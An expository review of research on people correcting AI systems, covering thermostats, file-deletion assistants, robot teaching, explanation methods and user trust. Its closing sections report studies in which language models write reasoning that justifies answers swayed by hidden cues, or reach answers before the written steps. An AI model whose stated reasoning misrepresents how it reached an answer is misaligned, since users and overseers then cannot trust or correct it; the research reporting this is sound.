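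The researchers selected pairs in which the memories had made a large difference, so the table doesn't show how often memory makes an everyday answer worse. Many of the memories were facts or guesses about the person, and people might be happier with an assistant that applied corrections they had asked it to keep. People did tend to prefer the answer with memories when those memories were relevant to the question and supported the answer's assumptions about them.

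*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes other tests for particular kinds of misuse. OP-Bench checks for irrelevant personal details, repetition and excessive agreement with the user, and PersistBench checks whether information from one part of someone's life turns up in another.

Automatic judges are a poor substitute for asking the user. When people clearly preferred one of two answers, they chose the one with memories 45% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time as the judge, and a model trained to predict human preferences chose it 81% of the time. A developer who relied on such judges could build an assistant that brings up personal details more often than its users want.

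## Can people teach a machine their everyday routines by correcting it?

Correcting a machine takes time now and saves time later, so it suits tasks that come up often. Suppose a household robot keeps putting mugs in the wrong cupboard, and its owner needs 5 seconds to move one. Explaining the mistake would take 60 seconds and prevent it in 80% of later cases. Each time the task comes up, the explanation saves an average of 0.8 × 5 = 4 seconds, so it has paid for itself after 60 ÷ 4 = 15 repetitions. In general,

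repetitions needed = time to correct ÷ (share of cases covered × cost of one error)

With one mug a day, the owner recovers the time spent explaining after about two weeks. For a task that comes up once a year, such as packing away the Christmas decorations, it would take 15 years. An explanation can also go out of date before it has saved as much time as it took. If the owner rearranges the cupboards after ten days, the 60-second explanation has saved only 40 seconds, and the robot needs a new one.

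| Situation | Average saving per repetition | Repetitions needed |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 4 seconds | 15 |
| The correction covers only 20% of cases | 1 second | 60 |
| The correction takes 10 seconds | 4 seconds | 3 |
| Each error costs a minute | 48 seconds | 2 |

Pathologists are willing to spend a minute or two on a ripple-down rule partly because the same comment can come up in many reports, but homes are less orderly than laboratories.

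### A thermostat that learned the exceptions

The Nest, released in 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It built a heating and cooling schedule in about a week from the temperature changes its owners made, then kept adapting it. In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013), 23 people in 19 households described living with a Nest, and ten of the households also kept a diary for up to about three weeks.

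Heating seems a good task for a machine to learn, because people adjust it often and many keep regular hours. Nine participants reported that the Nest thermostat remembered their settings well enough, and many of them had a regular schedule or liked a constant temperature. Eight others found that it didn't learn well.

The Nest thermostat recorded people's temperature changes but not their reasons for making them. One man turned the temperature down because his pregnant daughter was visiting and disliked the heat, and the Nest added the change to his regular schedule. He could edit the schedule or switch the learning off, but he had no convenient way to mark a change as temporary. A visit of a few days is too short to be worth teaching the thermostat about, but the Nest learned from it anyway, which gave him another mistake to correct.

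Owners also had little idea what their corrections did, because the Nest gave no explanations. One man adjusted the temperature constantly in his first week, found that the learned schedule was "all over the map", and erased it. From then on he made at most three changes a day. He also found that the Nest stopped learning after he deleted the temporary changes it had stored, and he assumed this was his fault.

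Once they had settled on a schedule, most participants paid less attention to it. That makes sense if the schedule is good, but later mistakes can go unnoticed. One woman discovered during the hottest week of the summer that her Nest thermostat had not been detecting when the house was empty and had left the air conditioning running.

Yang and Newman suggest that the thermostat keep learning as before but let owners flag exceptions. Flagging might take two seconds, so it could be worth doing even for a single evening. They didn't test the idea, and they point out that people may not realise a change is an exception when they make it. Their participants were mostly men with technical skills, using the first version of the product. An assistant that stores notes in words has an advantage because its user can tell it that a change applies only "while my daughter is staying".

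### Rules for deleting files

Some office routines are easier for people to state. *Please delete that! Why should I?* (Siebers and Schmid, 2019) describes Dare2Del, a research system that suggests computer files to delete. The system learns rules for recognising irrelevant files and explains each suggestion by putting the rule behind it into words.

Some of the program's rules come from the law or the employer, and others from personal preference. Göbel, Niessen and colleagues (2022) give an example of each in *Explanatory machine learning for justified trust in human-AI collaboration*. A company must keep invoices for ten years, whereas a user may be happy to delete the PDF of a presentation if the PowerPoint file still exists. Users can enter such rules directly, and the program also learns from their responses to its suggestions.

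Suppose Dare2Del, a system that suggests files to delete, offers to delete one of Alice's PDFs because she still has the PowerPoint file. She wants to keep the PDF because she sent it to a client. Rejecting the suggestion saves only that file, but if she also corrects the explanation by adding "unless I have sent it to someone", she saves similar files that she has sent. *Interactive Learning with Mutual Explanations in Relational Domains* (Schmid, 2021) uses Dare2Del to illustrate learning from corrections to both decisions and explanations.

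The published tests provide little evidence of how well such corrections work. Five administrative workers at a large company used a restricted version of Dare2Del for a month on a copy of their own file system. The workers' feedback was generally positive, but Göbel and colleagues give no figures for it. Their controlled experiments used students and an invented library archive. While the students filed theses, Dare2Del interrupted them 12 times to suggest a deletion, and gave an explanation half the time.

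In the first experiment, 61 students accepted 36% of the suggestions, and they accepted far more of those that came with an explanation. They couldn't check whether the explanations were true. In the second, 33 students could look through the files themselves, and they did so for 70% of the suggestions. They also accepted 70% of the suggestions, and explanations still made them somewhat more likely to accept. They checked less as the session went on. This was harmless because the explanations were always correct, but a real assistant will sometimes be wrong. The students could only accept or reject a suggestion, so the experiments test whether explanations persuade people, not whether people can correct them.

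It's also unclear how much time a deletion assistant can save. *Deletion Considered Harmful* (2025) reports that people who deleted more tended to be worse at finding their files and less satisfied. This is a correlation, and people who struggle to find things may delete more for that reason. But deciding what to delete takes effort, and keeping an unneeded file does little harm. Deleting a needed one can do far more. If a rule saves 4 seconds per file, but one deletion in 1,000 removes a document that takes 67 minutes to replace, the rule saves no time on average.

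### Finding out which details matter

A robot's owner may have trouble correcting it because they can't see why it failed. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that learned to fetch mugs in a factory where all the mugs were ceramic or metal. At home, its owner asks for a glass mug and the robot crashes into the coffee table. The owner might blame the table or the mug's position, when the robot actually failed because the mug was glass.

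Their method uses a counterfactual, which here means a version of the same scene in which the robot would have succeeded.

1. **Demonstrate.** The owner shows the robot once how to fetch the glass mug.
2. **Search.** A program alters properties of the scene, such as the mug's colour or material, and simulates what the robot would do. It looks for the smallest number of changes that makes the robot's actions match the owner's to within a small margin at every step. Here, one change is enough: with a ceramic mug, the robot succeeds.
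3. **Ask.** The owner sees the failed attempt and the successful one, and answers whether the material should matter.
4. **Retrain.** If it shouldn't, the program copies the demonstration with the mug in every other material it knows, keeps the owner's actions the same, and trains the robot on all the copies.

The copies work like the counterexamples that Teso and Kersting add for an image classifier, with the owner's movements in place of a label. The owner's answer in the third step determines how widely the correction applies. Someone who thinks of the glass object as a cup rather than a mug would say that the material matters, and the program would then make no copies. The robot can't tell from the demonstration whether the material matters, because the movements are the same either way.

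This makes correction more likely to save the user effort, because one demonstration and one answer can cover mugs of every material. The most varied of the three test settings had objects in 81 colours, so a user who said colour didn't matter could turn one demonstration into 81, one for each colour.

Peng and colleagues tested the method in person with 20 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The simulated tasks were moving to a coloured target, finding a key and unlocking a door, and placing objects on a table with a robot arm. In a pilot with the robot arm, five other people tried to identify the relevant properties without counterfactuals, and none did better than chance. In the main study, each person judged 12 failures, first from the robot's behaviour alone and then with a counterfactual. People identified the cause significantly more often with the counterfactual,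 especially with the robot arm. Some of the improvement may have come from trying the same question twice, since the counterfactual always came with the second try. More accurate answers also led to better robot performance after retraining.

When the task did depend on a property, as in "go to the blue object", people recognised this 79% of the time, so they weren't dismissing every difference as irrelevant. But the researchers assigned the goals, and a program supplied the demonstrations. The study therefore shows that people can answer the question, but not that they would find the process worthwhile in their own kitchen. The method needs a list of properties that might matter and a way to edit them in the scene, which is much harder in a cluttered room. It also can't accept an answer such as "blue and green are fine, but not red".

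### Showing, speaking and correcting

Highly practised actions, like recognising a face, are hard to put into words. But as Schmid (2024) points out in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, people can often still spot a mistake, and perhaps the wrong assumption behind it. A system can use this ability by letting people demonstrate a routine, watch what it has learned and object to the parts that are wrong.

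Kim, He and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, built such a system for activities that involve several people. They tested it on soccer tactics with 20 experienced players who had no programming background. The players wore headsets on a lawn, which added virtual teammates, opponents and a ball to the real scene. They moved around physically but passed and shot with hand controllers.

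Suppose a player wants to teach a way of luring a defender out of position. She moves to the side of the field to receive a pass, explaining as she goes that if the defender follows her, she should pass back to her teammate, and otherwise she should shoot. The system records her movements, actions and words with their times. A model that processes both images and text then writes a program, which contains something like this:

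- Move to either side of the field, where the teammate has a clear line for a pass.
- Wait for the ball.
- If the way to the teammate is clear, pass. If the way to the goal is clear, shoot.

The player sees the program as a diagram of boxes and arrows, so she doesn't have to read the code. She then watches a virtual player carry it out while a voice gives the reason for each action. To correct the program, she can either select a box or pause the action and mark a spot on the grass, then say what should change ("move further out, to about here"). The model then rewrites that part of the program.

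Each of the 20 participants gave two demonstrations. They could then comment once on the diagram and once on the narrated performance, but 16 gave only one round of feedback in total. Nineteen participants agreed that teaching the system was easy, and 18 agreed that correcting it was easy. All 20 found the narrated performances easy to follow, compared with 16 for the diagram.

The programs improved, though less uniformly than the ratings might suggest. Kim and colleagues measured completeness by having each player sketch the intended tactic as a diagram and counting how many of its boxes and arrows the program contained. The first programs averaged 77%. Feedback raised completeness by an average of 16.68%, but this figure covers only 12 people, whose results varied widely. Players drew their sketches after seeing the system's diagrams, which may have influenced what they drew. Players also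 scored the virtual player's performance. That score started at 70% and rose by an average of 6.87%, which was not statistically significant.

For seven of the 20, neither measure improved. In four cases the program got stuck waiting for a condition that never came true, and the player couldn't see which one. Two players wanted the virtual player to run in a curve, but the system could only produce direct paths. In two cases the model lacked the earlier demonstrations when it made the repair, and deleted parts the player wanted to keep. One player ended a comment with "Okay, we can stop here", and the model cut the program short at that point.

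What players said greatly affected the programs. One player stayed close to a teammate while talking only about moving to the side, and the program left out the need to stay close. Of the ten players whose first programs scored above 80% on either measure, nine explained the purpose of their actions, and seven described what to do if things went differently. Most of the other players left out one or the other. This suggests that a teaching system should ask about purposes and alternatives instead of relying on people to mention them.

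A spoken correction changes the system's program, so it applies every time the program runs. But each session took only an hour, so the study doesn't show whether the corrections would still suit the players a month later, or how much work it would take to keep the program up to date. The learner was also a virtual player, not a physical robot. In a smaller trial, three people taught a robot to fetch a box when a factory worker raised a hand, and all three ended up with a program that did what they wanted. Basic actions such as moving and picking things up were built in, so the system can learn when to fetch the box but not how to grip it.

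## Do people notice wrong reasons, and how does correcting affect their trust?

A wrong reason behind a right answer is easier to miss than a visible mistake, such as a virtual soccer teammate running to the wrong spot. If Alice's mail program correctly files Bob's hockey message under sports, but does so because of his name, she has to read the explanation, recognise "Bob" as a bad reason and care enough to change it. How well people do this seems to depend a lot on what they already know or suspect.

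### Looking for a confounder nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a finished network that detects arthritis in knee x-rays. Nobody has told her that the network relies on a hospital tag that appears in some of the images. They ask whether explanations would reveal this to her.

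The researchers planted confounders in three collections of images: hand x-rays, knee x-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. In the training data, one class carried a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To test whether a network relied on the confounder, the researchers added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as flawed if it moved more than 85% of these images to the marked class, and as sound if it moved less than 10%.

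When an x-ray contained the tag, the saliency maps of the flawed networks highlighted it fairly well. On the hand x-rays, the maps' similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 (1 means identical), depending on the method. For the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21.

The maps also highlighted the tag for sound networks, which didn't use it. These maps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the same ideal map. A user who trusted one would correct a fault that didn't exist. On x-rays without a tag, the maps had no tag to highlight. The maps of flawed and sound networks differed somewhat on those images, but an engineer with only one network couldn't make that comparison.

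Two other kinds of explanation also helped only if the user knew what to look for. One measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user illustrates with example images. It could expose the tag, but only if someone thought to test for tags. The scores for ordinary concepts, such as the parts of the hand that radiologists examine, were similar in flawed and sound networks. The other kind lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. To find the problem this way, an engineer would have to start from a tagged x-ray and notice that the listed images have tags too.

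Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Only some participants received a warning about possible confounders. The table gives the median answers.

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
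|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had a warning and saw concept scores rejected the flawed model. Without a warning, explanations lowered its rating from 4 to a neutral 3, so they made people more hesitant without convincing them that anything was wrong. People who saw influential training images were just as hesitant about the sound model. The ratings also look noisy, since people who had a warning but no explanations preferred the flawed model to the sound one.

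Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a visible confounder that people already suspect, but don't reliably reveal one they don't suspect. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown confounders, and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do this.

A user in a correction loop may be more likely than the engineer to notice the confounder, because the program keeps showing examples from data in which it is common. Someone who looks at explanations for twenty horse pictures will probably see the source tag. It still helps to suspect a problem, as it helped the researchers who found that their network was using agar to recognise diseased leaves.

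### When people know the right rule

People find a wrong reason much more easily when they know the right one. Teso and Kersting showed this with a questionnaire for 17 undergraduates on an introductory deep learning course, as part of their work on CAIPI, the method that adds counterexamples. The students watched a system learn to classify nine-pixel black-and-white images. They knew the correct rule, that an image is positive if its two top corners are white.

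Participants saw three sessions of five rounds each. All three sessions used the same images, predictions and labels. The predictions were wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two. The first session had no explanations. In the second, the system highlighted the two pixels that supposedly mattered most, and from the fourth round these were the two top corners. In the third, the highlighted pixels never matched the rule.

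| Session | Believed it had learned to classify correctly | Believed it had learned the right rule | Wanted to test it on ten more images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 65% | 35% | 82% |
| Explanations became right | 76% | 65% | 71% |
| Explanations stayed wrong | 29% | 12% | 41% |

Eleven students believed that the system had learned the rule when its explanations became right, but only two did when they stayed wrong. Nothing else had changed, so the students must have noticed the explanations and taken them into account. When the explanations were wrong, most students also stopped believing that the system could classify the images, although it had just classified two correctly.

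Detection was about as easy here as it can be, because two of nine pixels were highlighted and the students could compare them with a rule they had just read. They also watched the same session three times with only the explanations changed, which made the explanations stand out. The students couldn't correct anything, so the questionnaire is evidence only about noticing wrong reasons.

### Finding the wrong step

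The steps of a mathematical solution are another case where readers can judge the reasons for themselves. They still have to find the mistake, and a long block of text can make that difficult. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether a different display would help. They analysed results from 125 undergraduates, each of whom checked ten solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four formats:

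- **Plain text:** the usual list of written steps.
- **Interactive text:** one step at a time, with buttons for moving back and forth. The problem and a summary of its numbers stay on the left, and each quantity keeps the same colour throughout.
- **Interactive code:** each step appears as a line in a simple program, next to the current values of its variables.
- **Interactive graph:** each quantity is a box, and lines between the boxes show how one leads to another.

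In the teacher's notebook problem, for instance, the graph would have one box for the 72 notebooks and another for the pack size, both leading to a box for the number of packs. A reader could check that division without reading the rest of the solution.

For each solution, the students decided whether it was correct. If they thought it wasn't, they also had to identify the faulty step.

| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the faulty step | Average time per solution |
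|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. The three did not differ significantly from one another on judging solutions, and no two formats differed significantly in time.

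The first column is hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions contained a planted error. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group, so a format could raise the score just by making students more suspicious. Zhou and colleagues chose this ratio so that each student would see all nine types of error without getting tired.

Finding the faulty step is better evidence, because a user can suspect a mistake without knowing where it is. Users must also find the step before they can edit the model's reasoning. On this measure, the gap between plain text and the graph was 19 percentage points. However, the paper reports the same overall test statistic for judging solutions, finding steps and time taken, so at least some of these statistics are probably misprints.

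The students also knew they were looking for mistakes, whereas most people who ask a language model for help want an answer. Current models get school mathematics right nearly every time, and a reader who has seen fifty correct solutions will probably check the next one less carefully. The students who worked with Dare2Del also checked less as the session went on.

### Do early mistakes colour later judgements?

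First impressions of a system can lead people to keep distrusting it after it improves or to overlook its later mistakes. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) found both effects in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*. People who saw the system make mistakes early tended to underestimate it. Those who saw it do well early tended to understand it better, but they also relied on it too much and made more mistakes of their own.

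This could be a serious problem for correction because the program usually chooses which cases to show, and its choice could affect how carefully the user checks later ones. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested this with 713 people in two experiments designed to resemble explanatory interactive learning.

Participants saw blurred photographs, each with one face. A box served as the explanation, marking where a classifier had supposedly found the face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The classifier didn't exist, so the researchers could decide when it seemed to make mistakes.

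In the first experiment, 359 people each checked 40 photographs, and the box was right in 60% of them. The classifier improved from 40% correct in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, declined from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third. The order made almost no difference to the quality of the corrections, with people's final boxes covering an average of 76%, 76% and 75% of the face in the three groups. How blurred the face looked mattered far more. The boxes covered 88% of the face in easy photographs and 62% in difficult ones.

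Pesenti and colleagues found that the order in which people saw the classifier's mistakes had one clear effect, in difficult photographs where the classifier's box was wrong. People who saw most of the mistakes early became slightly less willing to follow the classifier. Their final boxes overlapped the classifier's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. They didn't seem to be aware of this change, because all three groups rated the classifier's accuracy and trustworthiness nearly the same, at about 3.1 out of 7.

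The second experiment, with 354 people, tested whether impressions carry over from one session to the next. In the first session, the classifier was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. Participants then waited five seconds while it supposedly learned from everyone's corrections, and all of them did an identical second session. There, the average quality of the corrections was 78% in every group, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how much they agreed with the classifier or trusted it. The researchers suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has been updated.

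Pesenti and colleagues point to two design differences that could explain why their results look so much better than the earlier ones. In the study by Nourani and colleagues, people chose which cases to inspect and couldn't correct the system, so their impression of it could influence what they looked at and when they relied on it. In the face experiments, everyone had to respond to every photograph, and they could see an error, such as a box around a tree, whatever they thought of the classifier.

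The reassuring result may therefore apply mainly to organised correction sessions. Alice decides which messages to open and which explanations to read, so she is more like the participants in the earlier study. If her program does well in its first week, she may stop checking its explanations. The box around a face is also an unusually simple explanation, because anyone who can find the face knows where the box should be. A highlighted hospital tag is harder to judge, because the user must decide whether the tag is a legitimate reason.

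### What correcting does to trust

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found that people trusted a system less when they could correct it, even if it then improved. Their 153 participants reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs in which a simulated system had drawn boxes around faces. Some deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and believed the system learned from this between rounds. The others only marked each result right or wrong, and believed their answers went to the researchers.

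Every participant saw 18 mistakes in total. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. After each round, participants estimated how accurate the system had been. At the end, they rated their agreement with three statements about trust, such as "The system performs reliably."

People who corrected the boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less than those who didn't, whether or not it had improved. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01) but small, accounting for roughly 4% and 5% of the variation in people's answers. People who made corrections could still tell whether the system was getting better or worse, and they gave much the same answers as everyone else when asked how much it had changed.

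Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that correcting makes mistakes more memorable, because users spend more time and effort on a wrong box than on a correct one. If so, the effect wouldn't go away just because the corrections were useful.

#### A follow-up with weaker results

The people who corrected boxes in that study also believed that the system was learning from them, so the groups differed in two ways. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested correcting and this belief separately. In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed a system's results on the same kind of photographs, and the system was always 80% accurate. Some people corrected the boxes and others only judged the results. In each group, only some believed that the system was updating.

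Believing in the updates made no significant difference to any measure. The effects of correcting were mixed:

- **Perceived accuracy:** no significant difference. The paper gives p = 0.050, right at the usual threshold, and counts it as not significant.
- **Trust:** no significant difference.
- **Perceived change:** a significant difference (p < 0.050). People who corrected boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed over the three rounds.

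In the abstract, the researchers write that correcting lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when the task had an objectively correct answer. That matches their 2020 study, in which correcting did not affect the third measure, perceived change. But in the new experiment, only perceived change was significant. The experiments also aren't independent, since two of the four groups in the newer one are participants from 2020. Together they suggest that correcting obvious mistakes may give people a slightly worse opinion of a system, but it isn't clear which opinion changes.

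#### Correcting words instead of boxes

The other two experiments in the 2026 paper are closer to Alice's situation. A naive Bayes classifier sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and listed the five words that had contributed most to each decision. The researchers had deliberately made it treat three words wrongly, so that "hardware", for example, counted towards history. One group of participants gave no feedback. A second corrected the subject and rated how relevant the words were. A third did the same, and also chose and ranked better words. People in the two feedback groups believed the classifier was learning from them, but it never changed and was right 80% of the time in every round.

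In the experiment with 144 online workers, correcting the explanations made no significant difference to people's trust in the classifier, how accurate they thought it was or how relevant they found the words. Repeating the experiment with 94 computer science students also showed no significant differences between the groups.

All the groups thought the classifier was improving. The online workers rated its accuracy higher in each successive round, and the students rated it higher in the third round than in the first. Easier passages at the end can't explain this, because the researchers varied the order of the rounds in the repetition. Corrections can't explain it either, because people who gave no feedback had the same impression. In the face experiment, all the groups thought the system was getting worse, although it was also constant.

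So a user's feeling that a system has improved is poor evidence that a correction worked. Alice should get better evidence by checking which messages have changed folders, as users can in EluciDebug.

Honeycutt and colleagues think the results differ because some tasks are more subjective than others. A face is either inside a box or not, so correcting the box feels like fixing a faulty machine's mistakes. People can disagree about the five most relevant words in a passage, so choosing them may feel more like teaching the system to think as they do. This would fit earlier studies of systems that users adjust to their own taste. In one study they cite, people who could adjust a research paper recommender found the same recommendations more relevant.

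This explanation is a hypothesis, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't vary subjectivity by itself. One task used photographs and the other used text. A list of words also gives more insight into a decision than a box does, and reading a passage takes longer than looking for a face. A better test would keep the task the same and vary only how subjective it is.

None of these systems learned from its users, and participants had to give the feedback their group's task required. In ordinary use, people correct a system when they want to and can give up, as some owners of learning thermostats did. People who choose to correct a system may react differently from those who have to.

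#### Explanations with no way to respond

Seeing a system's faults can also be unpleasant for people who can't do anything about them. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) compared people who could and couldn't give feedback, with and without explanations. When the model was poor, explanations frustrated people who couldn't give feedback. With a better model, the results suggested that a system shouldn't ask for detailed feedback unless it explains itself. Participants expected the model to correct itself whether or not they had given feedback or seen explanations.

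## Does a corrected explanation mean a corrected decision?

After Alice corrects her mail program, its explanations may look right even though it still sorts messages as it did before. An explanation is a report about a decision, and editing a report doesn't necessarily change what it describes. A correction can reach the decision in two ways. The system may compute its decision from the explanation, so that any change to the explanation carries through. Otherwise, the explanation and the decision must share a cause, so that training that changes the explanation also changes the decision. The second way is less reliable, because training can sometimes change the explanation alone.

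### How closely explanations are tied to decisions

*Causal Explanations Over Time* (Dhami and Kersting, 2025) distinguishes explanations built into a model, as in a decision tree, from those that a program such as LIME produces afterwards. EluciDebug's word list is built in, but Teso and colleagues point out that explanatory interactive learning usually relies on explanations extracted afterwards. The table divides explanations further, from those most closely linked to the model's decision to those least closely linked.

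| Explanation | Link to the decision | Effect of a correction |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, such as rules or word weights | The system computes the decision from it | Changes every decision that uses the rule or weight |
| A step that the answer passes through, such as concepts | The decision depends on it, unless information leaks past it | Changes this answer, but not how the model computes the concept |
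| An approximation made afterwards, such as a saliency map or LIME | It comes from the same model, but describes behaviour around one input | Needs retraining, which may change the explanation more than the decision |
| Free text, such as written reasoning | The model may use the text, ignore it, or write it after reaching an answer | Works if the model goes on to use the text |

### When only one kind of explanation improves

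Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, tested whether a network that looks right under one explanation method also looks right under others. They used the handwritten digits with misleading patches and the penalties from the earlier benchmark, alone and in combination:

loss = loss for wrong answers + λ₁ × penalty₁ + λ₂ × penalty₂ + …

As before, each λ sets a penalty's strength. The researchers then examined the networks with four explanation methods. Two of these, LIME and integrated gradients (which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one), were not used in training. The last four columns show how much of the patch each method highlighted, averaged over five runs.

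| Training | Accuracy | Gradients | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 78.9% | 23% | 41% | 39% | 60% |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 32% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 12% | 21% | 2% | 33% |
| Influence penalty | 99.1% | 2% | 18% | 15% | 38% |
| Gradient and Grad-CAM | 98.1% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 30% |
| Gradient and influence | 98.9% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 31% |
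| All three | 98.3% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 28% |

After a model was trained with the gradient penalty, a user looking at its gradient maps would think the problem was solved, while one using LIME would think it was still there. Combining the gradient and Grad-CAM penalties nearly removed the patch from three of the four kinds of map, but required more computing.

The network trained with the gradient penalty scored 98.8% on test images whose patches had random shades, the same as a network trained without patches, so it can't have been relying on the patches much. Friedrich and colleagues take the remaining highlights as a sign that the networks still relied on wrong reasons, but the highlights may instead be errors by LIME. The researchers also note that the leftover scores cast doubt on the explanation methods. In the earlier benchmark, they found that different kinds of map could contradict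 each other about the same corrected network.

A model's explanations can also improve while its decisions get worse. When Friedrich and colleagues added HINT's reward for focusing on the right region to the Grad-CAM penalty, the share of the patch that gradients highlighted fell from 12% to 1%, but accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.6%.

### Why a zero gradient proves little

A gradient shows only what happens when a feature changes slightly. In the earlier bird model, the background was 1 for water and −1 for land, and the score had to be 2 for water birds and −2 for land birds. Suppose a network ignores the bird completely and computes

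score = 3 × background − background³

The score is 3 − 1 = 2 with water in the background and −3 + 1 = −2 with land. The network therefore fits all the training pictures, in which water birds always have water behind them. Its gradient is 3 − 3 × background², which is zero for both backgrounds, so the gradient penalty is also zero. But the background still determines every answer, and a water bird on land scores −2. The curve is flat at the two points where there are training pictures and steep between them. The model with two fixed weights couldn't behave like this, because its slope is the same everywhere.

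In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) prove for one family of functions that a model can have zero gradients for an irrelevant feature at the training points and still respond to that feature, unless the function is very smooth. Forcing a network to be that smooth can make it less accurate. They propose searching during training for larger changes to the irrelevant region that do the most damage, and training the network to answer correctly despite them.

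They tested this on pictures with a handwritten digit in one half and a decoy in the other. In training, the decoy revealed the digit, but in the test it matched a different, randomly chosen digit. Accuracy was 15% with ordinary training, 73% with the gradient penalty, 68% with the larger changes, and 97% with both together. The penalty had weakened the influence of the digit as well as the decoy, while the larger changes had preserved the digit's influence but hadn't fully removed the decoy's.

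### When a model ignores its own checklist

A language model that fills in a checklist before answering looks like a concept bottleneck model, but it can still use the original question. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether answers follow from such steps. In one task, a model graded a chemistry answer by marking six to eight statements true or false, and the grade was the sum of the points for the statements marked true. They changed some of the marks, returned the checklist to the model, and checked whether its new grade matched the new sum. They tested twelve models, and the table covers two of the largest.

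| Task | Qwen3 235B, own steps | Qwen3 235B, edited steps | Llama 3.1 70B, own steps | Llama 3.1 70B, edited steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 83% | 83% | 70% | 77% |
| Checking claims | 45% | 12% | 81% | 74% |
| Checking statements against a table | 66% | 77% | 47% | 64% |
| Predicting the output of code | 74% | 17% | 60% | 47% |

The percentages measure how often the answer matched the steps. Qwen followed edited checklists well when it had to add up marks. It rarely followed an edited step in a program's execution, probably because it could work out the result from the code itself.

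Many of these edits were false, and ignoring a false edit can be sensible. But most models were more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error, which is the opposite of what a user needs. This may be partly because the models had made errors mainly on the harder cases.

Stronger instructions to trust the edited steps had small and inconsistent effects. Having the model pass its steps to a separate program that calculated the answer worked much better. In most cases, the loss of consistency after an edit then fell below 3 percentage points. This method makes the answer depend on the checklist, but it is possible only when a fixed rule connects the two. The researchers switched off Qwen's separate reasoning mode, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length.

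### Changing and removing written reasoning

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two early experiments on free text, both from 2023. Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and the model could still reach the right answer. Turpin and colleagues put superficial cues in the prompt that swayed models' answers, and the models wrote reasoning to justify those answers.

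In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence of reasoning at a time from the output of 16 models. The table shows how often this changed the answer for five of them.

| Model | Judging whether a review is positive | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 35.6% | 92.5% |
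| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

Written reasoning can matter even when this figure is low. Kimi solved 96% of the mathematics problems with written reasoning and 2% without it, even though removing almost any single sentence made no difference. If two sentences contain the same fact, removing either one alone changes nothing. Users may still be able to correct the reasoning, because in-place editing also removes whatever depended on the wrong step, whereas deleting one valid step leaves the rest of the argument in place.

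Correcting a reasoning step may not change the answer if the model had already reached that answer before writing the step. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), researchers cut off models' reasoning at steps that seemed to come after the model had reached its answer. This preserved or improved the answer more often than cutting at comparable steps elsewhere. Tests that alter the whole text can't identify these late steps because, as *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) points out, they don't measure how much the answer depends on each step.

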